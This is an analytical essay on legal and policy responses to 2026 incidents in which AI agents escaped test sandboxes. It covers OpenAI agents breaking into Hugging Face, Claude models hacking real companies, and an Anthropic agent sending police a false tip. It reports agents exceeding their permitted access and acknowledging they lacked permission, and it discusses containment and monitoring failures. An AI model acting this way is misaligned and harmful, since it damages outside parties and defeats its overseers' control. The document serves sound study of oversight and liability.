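A reporting duty that depends on an incident's cause therefore depends on a guess by a company with an interest in the answer. To avoid reporting an incident, the company may find it convenient to call it a configuration error, since SB 53 has no category for those. The same company may prefer to emphasise its model's capability in publicity. A rule that requires a report under either description removes the incentive to choose a label that avoids reporting.

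There are still reasons to consider cause. Responding to a stolen model requires police and intelligence agencies, while responding to an escaped agent requires engineers who can find and stop it, and perhaps a warning to other developers whose models might also escape. Researchers may also want to study the two separately. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which compares reporting systems in nine safety-critical industries, covers only incidents that AI systems cause and excludes those in which outsiders compromise a system, though it acknowledges that the two can be related. That limit is reasonable for a study, but it would not work as a rule for who must report, because an outsider's attack and a model's escape can look the same on the first day.

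The Code addresses this by not requiring the root cause in the first report, which only has to give the chain of events as far as the company knows it. The company then sends updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The final report must describe both the model's outputs that led to the incident and any safeguards that failed or were bypassed. The regulator would therefore have evidence about both the model's conduct and the company's security, though a court might still need to separate them later.

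The Code and both state laws treat reporting as separate from blame, though a developer may fear that reporting early amounts to confessing. The Code's signatories recognise that a report "is not an admission of wrongdoing", and both state laws exempt reports from public records requests. The rewritten RAISE Act also preserves a developer's right to argue that some other person or factor was responsible. A report might still help a claimant despite these provisions.

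Severity is a more defensible basis for the reporting duty than cause, but if companies report only deaths and injuries, governments will miss less harmful events that could have warned them. Under the Code, a "near miss" is an event that could have become a serious incident but didn't. Companies must consider near misses when reviewing their own safety frameworks, but they report them to regulators only as background to a serious incident. Requiring a report of every near miss could overwhelm regulators, since models try to leave their sandboxes fairly often. A workable compromise might be to require a report whenever a developer's model enters an outsider's computer system without permission. This rule would have covered the OpenAI and Meta incidents and all four Claude incidents, and a company could apply it without knowing why the model entered the system.

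Even such a rule would not help if the company never noticed the incident. Every deadline in the three texts starts when the developer learns something, so a developer that doesn't monitor its tests has less to report than one that does. New York's reference to facts that support a reasonable belief partly remedies this, because a company that has the facts can't wait for its managers to draw the conclusion. But the company must still have learned the facts, so a duty to report works properly only alongside a duty to monitor.

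### What regulators have done since July

The European AI Office, which gained its enforcement powers in August, has sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests for information. The Office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relayed a Euronews report. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, announced the requests in October and said they dealt with security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used. These are all things a company does, so the inquiry so far looks more like an examination of the companies' care than of the models' aims, although Virkkunen also insisted that AI "must remain under human direction".

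In a later case, OpenAI filed no formal report on a security incident known as RubyGems, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, which cited confirmation from a Commission spokesperson. The AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company. Euractiv added that the Act isn't entirely clear about how serious an incident must be to require a report. A missing report may do little harm if regulators already know the facts, but informal contact leaves other companies unsure which incidents they must report. By late November, the AI Office was briefing the Act's advisory forum on its enforcement work and on recent incidents, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

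The most forceful inquiry in the United States is by the Federal Trade Commission under consumer protection law, which is much older than the incident-reporting laws. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (October 2026) that the agency had demanded documents from Anthropic and OpenAI about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that the agency also wanted testimony from Anthropic's executives and had sent similar demands to people at other AI companies.

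The FTC is using its power over unfair or deceptive business practices, which doesn't require it to find that anyone lost control of a model. A company that exaggerated its safeguards could have deceived its customers even if those safeguards held. The inquiry could still produce the evidence most lacking about July, because the FTC can subpoena internal messages and the people who made the decisions.

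Legislators have been slower to change the reporting rules. The first response in Congress was the proposal to require a kill switch. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to SB 53 every year from 2027, but only to the definitions of which models and developers the law covers. New York's new office can suggest changes to any part of the RAISE Act, starting with its first annual report in 2028.

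None of the three texts requires an independent investigation. Officials in California and New York review what companies send them, and the Code requires developers to investigate themselves. After the break-in, METR called for independent investigations into root causes, according to The Decoder. An invitation to investigate is a poor substitute for the legal power to do so. When OpenAI invited METR in, it could exclude its own safeguards from the scope of METR's work.

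Aviation offers a precedent for separating investigation from blame. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates air accidents whether or not the airline agrees, and federal law keeps the board's accident report out of lawsuits for damages. A similar body for AI could examine the model's transcripts and the company's decisions together and publish its findings on both. Developers would probably object to outsiders reading their most sensitive records, and the board would need engineers who understand frontier models, most of whom work for the companies it would investigate.

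## Who is liable when an AI system escapes

Reporting an incident to a government doesn't compensate the victims, who normally have to sue. Klonick listed unclear liability among the problems the July break-in revealed. In common-law countries, victims usually sue for negligence. A developer owes a general duty of care to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, as an article on Lawfare explains, and may have to pay damages if it was careless in developing, storing or releasing a system. Carelessness in storing a model could include letting someone steal it.

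Strict liability rules make companies pay for harm without proof of carelessness, while computer-crime laws require intent or knowledge. The difference between losing control of a system and failing to secure it is important under some of these rules but almost irrelevant under others.

### How courts set the standard of care

The best-known account of the standard of care comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about an unattended barge. In January 1944 the *Anna C* broke loose in New York Harbor, hit a tanker whose propeller punctured its hull, and sank with its cargo. A tug's crew had mishandled the mooring lines, but the barge's attendant had also been away for 21 hours. Judge Learned Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on the probability of an accident (P), the size of the loss (L) and the burden of taking precautions (B). An owner who omits a precaution is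 negligent if B is less than P multiplied by L. Hand concluded that somebody should have been aboard during working hours.

Most precautions reduce a risk without removing it, so a precaution's cost should be compared with the expected loss it prevents. In a hypothetical example, monitoring a series of AI tests would cost $2 million and cut the chance of a $100 million loss from 5% to 1%. Monitoring would reduce the expected loss from $5 million to $1 million, a saving of $4 million for $2 million, so omitting it would be careless. If monitoring cut the chance only to 4%, it would reduce the expected loss by $1 million, and a reasonable company could do without it.

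Nobody knows the right numbers to put into the formula for an AI test, and juries rarely attempt the calculation anyway. They consider what a reasonable company would have done. The formula still helps show which facts matter. Each warning OpenAI received raised the probability of harm (P), whatever its starting value, and the burden of precautions (B) was low because the company had already built the monitoring it left out. The loss (L) includes losses to strangers, which a company might otherwise ignore. The economist Alex Tabarrok, quoted in *When AI Becomes The Hacker* (Zick, 2026), called a laboratory test that imposes costs on third parties a "classic externality".

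A developer might reply that its competitors took no more care than it did. Judge Learned Hand rejected that defence in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), after two tugs lost barges full of coal in a storm off New Jersey. The crews had no working radios to hear the forecast, but few tug owners supplied radios at the time. Hand still held the owners liable, writing that some precautions are so important that "even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission". Common practice remains good evidence of what is reasonable, especially in a new field. That evidence would not help OpenAI much, since live monitoring was common even outside the leading AI companies.

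### Escapes by agents with wills of their own

An AI agent selects its own targets, so a developer might argue that it shouldn't be liable for the agent's choices. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, rejected a similar argument in *Home Office v Dorset Yacht* (1970). Seven boys from a borstal, a type of youth prison, were staying on an island in Poole Harbour with three officers. According to the claim, the officers went to bed and left the boys unsupervised. The boys, several of whom had absconded before, took a yacht to escape and damaged another.

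The government argued that nobody should be liable for wrongs committed by people who are not acting on their behalf. The Lords held that the officers could owe a duty of care to the owners of the damaged yacht. The officers were there to prevent escapes, and taking a boat is the obvious way off an island. The Lords did not rule on whether these officers had been careless.

The argument for a duty may be stronger when an AI agent escapes. The boys were legally responsible for what they did, so the yacht's owners could in theory have sued them. Fortune's *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (2026) called the law unclear on whether OpenAI's agents are separate entities or an extension of the company. But *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) points out that tort law still treats every AI system as an object. Like a dog, an AI system can injure people but can't be legally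 responsible for the injury, so a victim can sue only the people and companies behind it.

One of the judges, Lord Diplock, limited the duty to people whose property was near enough for the officers to foresee damage to it during the escape. The duty would not cover a burglary in another town a month later. An AI agent that gets online can reach almost any company at once, so physical distance does not narrow the set of foreseeable victims in the same way. Some targets are still more foreseeable than others. OpenAI's agents had used Hugging Face credentials during training in May, which made the site a more likely victim than a company chosen at random. The company that Claude Opus 4.7 attacked was foreseeable because anyone who searched for the fictional company's name could have found the real one.

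### When a zero-day or a model's choice breaks the chain of causation

Even a careless company is not liable for harm if something so unexpected intervened that attributing the harm to the company would be unfair. Lawyers say such an event breaks the chain of causation.

Courts usually require only that the kind of harm be foreseeable, not the exact way it comes about, so harm from an escape through a zero-day, a flaw unknown even to the software's maker, can still be foreseeable. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workmen left paraffin lamps around an open manhole. A boy knocked a lamp into the hole and was severely burned in an explosion. The Lords allowed his claim because burns were a foreseeable result of leaving the lamps there, even though the explosion was not. Similarly, a developer testing how well models break into computers can foresee that a model will find some unknown flaw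 in the developer's own sandbox.

A zero-day vulnerability is a good defence for a developer that took every other reasonable precaution, because no carelessness on its part contributed to the harm. But the defence is weak if monitoring would have exposed the intrusion regardless of how it began.

The model's own choice is an even weaker excuse. Conduct can be careless because of what someone else is likely to do. Under the Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of American law, the careless party can still be liable when that person does it, even if the act is a crime. One reason to put a model in a sandbox is that it may choose to do something its developer doesn't want, so the developer can hardly treat such a choice as an outside event.

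Liability is more complicated when a model is stolen. In *Stansbie v Troman* (1948), a decorator left a customer's house unlocked for two hours and had to pay for the jewellery that a thief took, because the purpose of locking the door was to keep thieves out. But if a criminal steals a model's weights and uses them a year later to attack a hospital, a court could easily find the harm too remote, because the hospital was never the developer's customer and a person freely chose to attack it. On causation, then, a developer may be easier to hold liable for what its model does by itself than for what a thief does with it. If so, describing a model as autonomous would make it harder for the developer to escape responsibility, although critics worry that such descriptions make it easier.

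### The kinds of loss that negligence law covers

The most serious obstacle for the victims of 2026 may be the kind of loss they suffered. The general duty of care covers harm to people's bodies and property, and the duties to avoid other kinds of harm are more limited. If an agent corrupts a company's files, the company can at least argue that its property was damaged. If an agent copies private data and leaves the originals intact, the company may have lost mainly staff time and customers' trust.

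Sometimes an AI system's actions cause no loss. In October, Anthropic disclosed that one of its internal agents had tried to fill in US visa applications and had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Kahn (2026) reports in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea* that nobody processed the applications or investigated the tip. Even if Anthropic was careless, it would be hard to find anyone who could sue it for negligence.

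Ramakrishnan, writing in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, proposes that courts widen the duty of care to cover economic and emotional injury when a model's behaviour closely resembles serious human wrongdoing. Ramakrishnan also proposes that courts borrow a "malfunction doctrine" from the law on defective products. Under this doctrine, a jury could hear a case without further evidence that the developer had been careless if the model did something much like a crime or clearly fell short of legitimate expectations of safety.

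The malfunction doctrine would let a claimant use the model's misbehaviour as evidence of the developer's carelessness. Anat Lior of Drexel University argued similarly in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) that if a self-driving car runs a red light, a court may reasonably infer fault without examining the car's data. A developer could object that any competent driver knows how to stop at a red light, but no company knows how to build an agent that always behaves. The inference would be fairer if it applied to the whole system, including the sandbox and the monitoring, because a developer has much more control over those than over the model's behaviour.

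### Strict liability for escaped things, animals and dangerous activities

Under strict liability, the claimant does not have to prove that the defendant was careless. In *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), a mill owner hired contractors to build a reservoir. They failed to seal some old shafts beneath it, and the water flooded a neighbour's mine. The mill owner had not been careless, but he had to pay because he had brought onto his land something likely to do harm if it escaped. The case resembles the Claude incidents, in which an outside supplier built the test environment. English courts have since confined the rule to damage to neighbouring land, so a hacked company could not rely on it.

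A similar rule applies to animals. In Kahn's example, a tiger's owner is liable in many jurisdictions if it hurts anyone, whatever steps the owner took to contain it. But under the traditional rule for dogs, an owner is strictly liable only after learning that the particular dog is dangerous. By analogy, once one of a developer's models has escaped, the developer might be liable for later escapes without proof of carelessness.

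American courts also impose strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with dynamite, because these remain seriously risky even when everyone takes reasonable care. Porcaro (2026) argues in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* that advanced AI fits this description. Developers themselves say that their models are getting better at breaking into systems and that safeguards will always be imperfect. Strict liability would also spare judges and juries from having to interpret cutting-edge research to decide what reasonable care requires.

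Under strict liability, a developer whose agent defeated excellent security would pay as much as one that had left a connection open by mistake. The victim would only have to prove that the agent caused the harm and that it was the kind of harm that makes the activity dangerous. Nobody would need to decide whether the incident was a loss of control or a failure of care.

The distinction still matters when a court decides whether strict liability applies. In 1990 a federal appeals court refused to impose it on a company that had shipped a toxic chemical by rail, after some of it leaked near Chicago. Judge Richard Posner reasoned that careful handling would have prevented the leak, so negligence law was adequate. That reasoning poses a difficulty for OpenAI's critics. If basic engineering would have prevented the break-in, as Khlaaf argues, OpenAI looks negligent, but testing such models looks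 less like an abnormally dangerous activity, which weakens the case for strict liability. The reverse is true if no reasonable precaution would have been enough. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, likewise questions whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care can't eliminate the risk to third parties.

Theft can also affect strict liability. English law excuses the owner of an escaped thing if a stranger released it. But in *Yukon Equipment v. Fireman's Fund* (1978), Alaska's supreme court held a company strictly liable after thieves blew up its explosives store to hide their theft. A developer whose weights were stolen might therefore be liable without fault in one jurisdiction but not in another.

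### Gabriel Weil's proposal and the objections to it

The law professor Gabriel Weil made a detailed case for strict liability in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He notes that nobody knows how to make powerful models reliably safe, so even careful developers put other people at risk. A court in a negligence case tends to look for a particular precaution the developer failed to take, such as reading a log. It seldom considers whether the developer should have trained the model at all or done more safety research first. Strict liability would make the developer pay for all the harm it caused, so it would have to weigh those decisions too.

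Weil also addresses disasters too large for any company or insurer to pay for. A developer has little financial reason to worry about damages beyond what it owns. He therefore proposes punitive damages, paid on top of compensation, after smaller incidents that could have gone much worse. Suppose a system has a one-in-a-million chance of causing $10 trillion in damage that nobody could pay, and a one-in-100 chance of causing a minor incident of a related kind. The expected unpayable loss is $10 million. A court would have to add $1 billion to the damages for the minor incident to make the developer bear that loss on average.

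Weil returned to the subject in October 2026 with *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, which called for three changes to hold companies responsible for the conduct of their systems and for catastrophic risks.

Courts may not accept any of this without legislation. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability under current law if they see AI as socially useful. Porcaro admits that the doctrine has traditionally depended on a risk of physical harm, not of financial loss or stolen data. The US Supreme Court has also indicated that punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation will rarely be constitutional, and an extra $1 billion for an incident that did $5 million of damage would be 200 times. One reader who replied to *We should push for no fault liability*, an online proposal,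 objected to punitive damages on principle, arguing that negligence is the right framework for the Hugging Face break-in and that OpenAI should pay only for the damage it caused.

In a paper whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Gans on Liability and Pricing of Dual-Use AI* (2026), Joshua Gans models a market in which attackers and defenders buy the same AI service. In his model, the prospect of compensation makes potential victims defend themselves less, which raises attackers' profits. The best level of liability therefore balances several effects and may be partial. The model concerns customers who misuse a product. It has less bearing on an attack that begins in a laboratory test, because the developer can prevent that attack much more cheaply than thousands of possible victims can prepare for it.

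Kahn mentions other possible drawbacks, including that strict liability could curtail open-source AI. This concern is serious because a developer that had published its weights would be exposed to claims over the conduct of operators it could neither supervise nor stop. Some supporters of open models would accept that liability as a consequence of an irreversible decision, but small developers might stop publishing their weights.

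One compromise is to impose strict liability only when there is too little evidence to judge fault. *Acting with AI* (2026) would keep fault-based liability wherever a court can reconstruct how people and the AI system planned a task together, but acknowledges that strict liability serves victims better when such evidence is genuinely unavailable. OpenAI kept detailed transcripts of the July attack, so a court could judge whether the company was at fault. A company that had kept no records would be liable without proof of fault, which would give developers a reason to log and monitor what their agents do.

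*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) considers going further than Weil, with strict criminal offences for developers whose agents create risks to society as a whole. It compares escaped agents to chemicals that get into waterways, for which British law can punish a company even if it was not negligent. It also gives the counterargument that researchers are already trying to make their systems safe. Punishing them for failing would be harsh if nobody knows how to succeed.

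### The defence that the AI acted on its own

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in its defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The law doesn't impose strict liability, but if an agent corrupts a hospital's files, its developer can't escape liability just by showing that nobody told the agent to do it.

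Under AB 316, a developer can still offer evidence that it did not cause the harm, that the harm was unforeseeable or that somebody else was at fault, and a claimant who sues for negligence still has to prove carelessness. The boundary may be difficult to apply, because a developer who cannot use the model's autonomy as a defence can still argue that no reasonable developer would have expected the model to act as it did.

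### The EU's Product Liability Directive

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive extends strict liability to software, including AI systems. Manufacturers are liable for harm from defective products even without proof of carelessness. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove that a product was defective or that the defect caused the harm, a court can presume either or both if they are likely. EU countries have until December 9, 2026 to write the directive into national law.

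Under the directive, a manufacturer's liability to the victim doesn't shrink because an outsider helped cause the damage, for example by exploiting a security flaw. If an AI assistant wipes a family's photographs, the manufacturer could be liable whether the assistant did so on its own or a hacker took it over through a flaw that made it defective.

The directive would not have helped Hugging Face, because only individuals can claim compensation under it. They can claim for death, injury, damage to property and lost data, but not for property or data they use solely for work. The directive also covers only products that go on the market after the deadline, and most of the agents in the July attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to sell.

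Fault could also become relevant again indirectly. In most countries a manufacturer will have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific knowledge of the time. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes a similar shift in American law, where claimants who allege a design defect must now usually show that a reasonable alternative design existed. A claimant who must show that a safer AI agent was possible comes close to having to prove negligence.

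### The intent that computer-crime laws require

If people had broken into Hugging Face, prosecutors could have charged them under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking. The Act generally applies only to someone who intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation. Zick points out that nobody at OpenAI intended to hack Hugging Face, and considers negligence a better fit.

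The intent requirement applies to the intrusion more than to the damage. Robert Morris, the student who released the 1988 worm, argued that he had not meant to crash anyone's computer. An appeals court upheld his conviction in 1991 because he had intended the program to enter other people's computers. OpenAI is in a better position because it intended its agents to stay offline, however poorly it enforced that.

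California's computer-crime law requires a person to act "knowingly". *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit that sued OpenAI in September, offers two ways to meet that test: the agents themselves knew they had no permission, or OpenAI's staff or officers caused the intrusion "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness".

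METR found many transcripts in which the agents acknowledged that they lacked permission. But an object can't have a guilty mind, so a court would have to treat the agents' reasoning as the company's own knowledge. The company's staff can know things, but LASST has weaker evidence that they did. Willful blindness normally means that somebody thought a fact highly likely and deliberately avoided confirming it. Overlooking an alert because of haste or confusion doesn't meet that standard, because even extreme carelessness isn't knowledge.

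### Dividing the bill between developer, supplier and victim

Several parties can be liable for the same harm. *Responsibility follows control*, an essay by the founder of the Drupal software project, argues that each party should answer for the choices it controlled. Model developers control training and release, companies that build products control permissions, and users control deliberate misuse. The principle is easy to apply to an internal test, where the developer usually makes all these choices, but harder to apply when a customer is involved. In an Australian case that Axios describes, a man wanted a place in a full exercise class, and his AI agent allegedly broke into the booking software and removed somebody else to make room. The man chose the goal, but the company behind the agent had much more influence over how the agent pursued it.

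Courts express these judgements as percentages. In another invented example, an agent escapes from a test and causes a $10 million loss. A court assigns 70% of the fault to the developer, 20% to the supplier of the test environment and 10% to the victim, who therefore recovers $9 million. If liability is joint and several, the victim can collect the full $9 million from the developer, which must then try to recover $2 million from the supplier. If each is liable only for its own share, the victim gets $7 million from the developer and bears the risk that the supplier can't pay.

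Anthropic would probably bear the largest share of liability for the Claude incidents, because it trained the models and wrongly told them they were offline. A company is generally not liable for an independent contractor's carelessness, but that rule would not protect Anthropic from liability for its own failure to check. Irregular, which built the test environments, could owe a separate duty to outsiders. A contract between the two companies may determine which one ultimately pays, but it can't remove an outsider's right to sue either.

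The victims bore some of the blame. The Record's *Anthropic says its AI hacked real-world companies in three incidents* reports that Claude got in by "exploiting weak passwords and unauthenticated endpoints". In most American states, a victim's own carelessness reduces its compensation. The reduction would probably be modest for a small company attacked by a tireless AI system that should never have been online. The Record adds that the theft of live data could create legal risks under British and European data protection law for the hacked company as well as for Anthropic. A victim might therefore face claims from its own customers before it recovers anything from the developer.

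Hugging Face has a stronger position because it detected the intrusion and shut the agents out, and because the agents needed previously unknown flaws to get that far. Any reduction would have to be based on those flaws or on how Hugging Face handled credentials its users had exposed.

### The lawsuits so far

Hugging Face has not sued OpenAI, though others have sued in San Francisco. The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI to publish the agents' records and asked for money.

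| Filed in 2026 | Claimant | Defendants | Legal basis | What it seeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 29 | LASST | OpenAI | Unfair competition, based partly on California's computer-crime law | An order against further unauthorised access, and legal fees |
| November 12 | Public Citizen and three other nonprofits | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division | Unfair competition, including a claim of public nuisance | An order stopping development of the most advanced models |
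| November 16 | The State of California | OpenAI | Public nuisance and unfair competition | An order to stop the harm, repayment of gains, and fines of $2,500 per violation |

California's Unfair Competition Law lets a claimant rely on breaches of other laws, and public nuisance covers interference with rights that everyone shares, such as public health and safety. Unlike an ordinary negligence claim for damages, both allow a court to order a company to change its behaviour even if no victim can prove the kind of loss that negligence requires.

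LASST still has to show that it lost money or property. It alleges in its complaint that staff "diverted dozens of hours of work" to briefing officials and the public about the break-in, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). That may be enough, because California's supreme court held in 2023 that a medical association could sue an insurer after diverting staff time to counter the insurer's practices. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

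The suit by Public Citizen and its allies is far broader. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the nonprofits call unlawful, including deploying systems that hack other people's computers and systems that can escape their developers' control. The nonprofits rely on past incidents and on warnings by the companies' own executives, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). They treat the ability to escape as a reason to stop development, so they don't need to show that any one developer guarded its models badly. A judge may hesitate to halt a whole industry on that basis, especially when legislators have chosen not to.

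California treats OpenAI's losses of control as evidence of carelessness. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction and calls the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable", given OpenAI's decision to test dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also accuses OpenAI of losing control, and reports that the company admitted to losing control of its agents over 80 times during testing. Only the losses that OpenAI knew about before July can count as warnings of the attack.

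The state also alleges that OpenAI misled the public by promising strict control and constant oversight of its tests. That claim depends on what the company said, so it could succeed even if the sandbox met every reasonable standard.

*California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" and argued that every major laboratory faces the same problem. The tug owners in *The T.J. Hooper* could have made a similar argument, since most tug operators did not supply radios, but the court still held them liable for not having working ones.

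## What the distinction does to arguments about catastrophe

The lawsuits over the 2026 incidents concern harm that has already happened. People also cite the incidents as evidence about a far greater harm, a lasting loss of control that could leave humanity extinct or permanently powerless. People who blame the July break-in on carelessness often conclude that it is little evidence about such a catastrophe, while those who call it a loss of control tend to treat it as a warning.

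### The deflationary argument

The argument against alarm has three steps:

1. The known escapes happened because developers secured their systems badly.
2. Developers can fix bad security by ordinary means, such as isolating test machines and watching what happens on them.
3. The known escapes are therefore no evidence that a catastrophe is coming.

Higgins comes close to making this argument in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives* (2026). Higgins writes that OpenAI's agents "were not properly restricted" and followed a logical path to an outside server, and that observers panicked because they believed the industry's stories about powerful agents. Jake Williams, a cybersecurity researcher, told Kahn and Forlini for *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026) that he strongly suspected a control failure in OpenAI's testing lab.

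The first two steps are largely right about the Claude and OpenAI incidents, but the third doesn't follow from the first two. Bad security explains how OpenAI's agents got out, but not why so many of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Even if developers can fix their security, they may not do so, and the same fixes may not hold against stronger models.

The incidents don't show that the best available containment fails, because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was using it.

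### Narayanan and Kapoor, before and after July

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor developed a fuller version of the deflationary view more than a year before the break-in. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) describes AI as a tool that people can keep under control without "drastic policy interventions or technical breakthroughs".

Narayanan and Kapoor argued in part that engineers already have many ways to control machines they don't fully trust. Engineers can limit a system's access to what its task requires, make its actions reversible, or install circuit breakers that halt it when it crosses a set threshold. They can also use a simpler, more reliable AI system to supervise a more capable one. Narayanan and Kapoor also expected market forces to encourage such precautions, because a badly controlled system makes too many mistakes to be good business. Their example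 was self-driving cars, where the cautious Waymo led the market while the more aggressive Cruise lost its licence and was due to close.

"AI as Normal Technology" treats catastrophic misalignment as speculative. It argues that the main defences against misalignment lie outside the model, in measures such as better cybersecurity and hardened infrastructure, which society needs anyway against human criminals. It acknowledges that its optimism about accidents might be misplaced if an agent run by an inconspicuous company escaped and copied itself, but it classes this as a form of misalignment.

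The July attack exposed a gap in the argument about markets. Narayanan and Kapoor expected AI's risks to come mainly from deploying systems rather than developing them. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a model that OpenAI never meant to sell, so it had no customers who could leave for a competitor. The attack also harmed another company. Narayanan and Kapoor had observed that companies often neglect safety when the harm falls on others, and that regulation is the usual remedy.

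Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) concede much of this in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*. They write that they paid too little attention to risks during development and testing, and that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They also underestimated how quickly AI could improve at hacking.

They still think the incidents are mainly a security problem, and that known methods of control would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. But they now say that controlling agents is not a solved problem, and that the methods will keep up with the models only if companies and governments invest in them. So they accept the first step of the deflationary argument and put a condition on the second. They also reject the assumption that a rogue agent is inherently catastrophic, and would rather identify particular dangers, such as cyberattacks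 and biological weapons, and build defences against each.

They also think the incidents support what they call the continuity hypothesis. The misbehaviour of "rogue" agents became widely known while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding their traces, so society had a warning. This is true of the known incidents, but an agent that hid its traces well would not be among them. Even clumsy agents can go unnoticed for a long time. Anthropic took about seven months to find the January incident in its own transcripts.

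### A worked example of the risk

A simple calculation with invented numbers helps show what follows from blaming security. Suppose there is a 0.5 chance that a capable model will make a serious attempt to escape for good. If it does, there is a 0.2 chance that its developer's security fails. If the model gets out, there is a 0.1 chance that nobody can ever bring it back under control. The risk of a lasting loss of control is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1, or 1%.

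| Situation | Attempt | Security fails | No recovery | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1% |
| Better-behaved model | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1% |
| Better security | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.1% |
| Both improvements | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.01% |
| Better security, but a stronger model | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.1 | 0.75% |

If the developer makes its security ten times as reliable, it removes 90% of the risk. Making attempts ten times rarer also removes 90%. These percentages are not shares of responsibility for the risk. They add up to 180% because each improvement would prevent many of the same catastrophes. Showing that better security would remove most of the risk therefore does not show that misalignment contributes little to it.

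This is also why Anthropic could blame its own incidents on both a failure of operational security and two alignment problems without contradicting itself or having to divide the blame between them.

The July attack is evidence about the first number, the chance of an attempt, as well as the second. Someone who raises their estimate of that chance from 0.25 to 0.5 because of the attack should also double their estimate of the total risk, however poor OpenAI's sandbox was. How much the attack should raise the first estimate is debatable, because OpenAI's agents were trying to pass a test and, as far as anyone has reported, none was trying to escape permanently.

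The evidence about recovery is more reassuring. OpenAI ended the runs within hours of starting to investigate, and has not reported that any agent resisted. Kapoor and Narayanan's defences outside the model would mainly reduce the third number, the chance that nobody can recover control. Cutting that chance tenfold would also remove 90% of the risk.

Kapoor and Narayanan argue that additional investment in control is likely to achieve more than additional investment in alignment. They could be right even if misaligned models contribute as much to the risk as bad security does, because the best investment depends on what each improvement costs. Companies can install monitoring this year, whereas nobody knows how to make attempts ten times rarer. But even after a developer has good security, making attempts ten times rarer would remove 90% of the remaining risk.

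### Whether stronger models will defeat good security

The last row of the table represents the main reply to the deflationary argument. If a stronger model can defeat good security 15% of the time, careful security reduces the risk from 1% to only 0.75%, a reduction of a quarter instead of nine-tenths.

That comparison slightly understates the value of security, since a stronger model would presumably defeat bad security more often too. If it succeeded 60% of the time, a careless developer would face a 3% risk, and careful security would again remove three-quarters of it. The remaining risk matters more, and it is 0.75% in both cases, seven and a half times what a careful developer faced with the weaker model.

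Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research asked Booth what we should expect from much more powerful models "if a model of this capability level cannot be contained". The July break-in shows only that OpenAI did not contain its models, which leaves open whether it could have. Hobbhahn made a claim that is easier to defend when he told Kahn and Forlini that the incident was clear evidence that society doesn't yet know how to build such agents "fully safely". Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network wants stronger containment, but told Booth that people should also prepare for a world where "even best practices aren't really good enough".

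One reason to expect this is that a model needs to find only one route out of a sandbox, so a developer has to close them all. A defender of ordinary security can answer that some precautions work even when nobody knows where the flaws are. A machine with no network connection can't reach another company's servers through an undiscovered flaw in a package service, and a person watching the run can stop an agent whatever route it took.

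Both precautions may become harder to use. A model can be tested in isolation, but companies want agents that write software and use the internet, and those agents need outside connections. Monitoring works only if the people or programs doing it can understand what they see. Ritika Verma of the Institute for Security and Technology argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (2026) that the ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace with what models can do. If Verma is right, monitoring, the precaution that would probably have helped most in July, will become less effective as models grow stronger.

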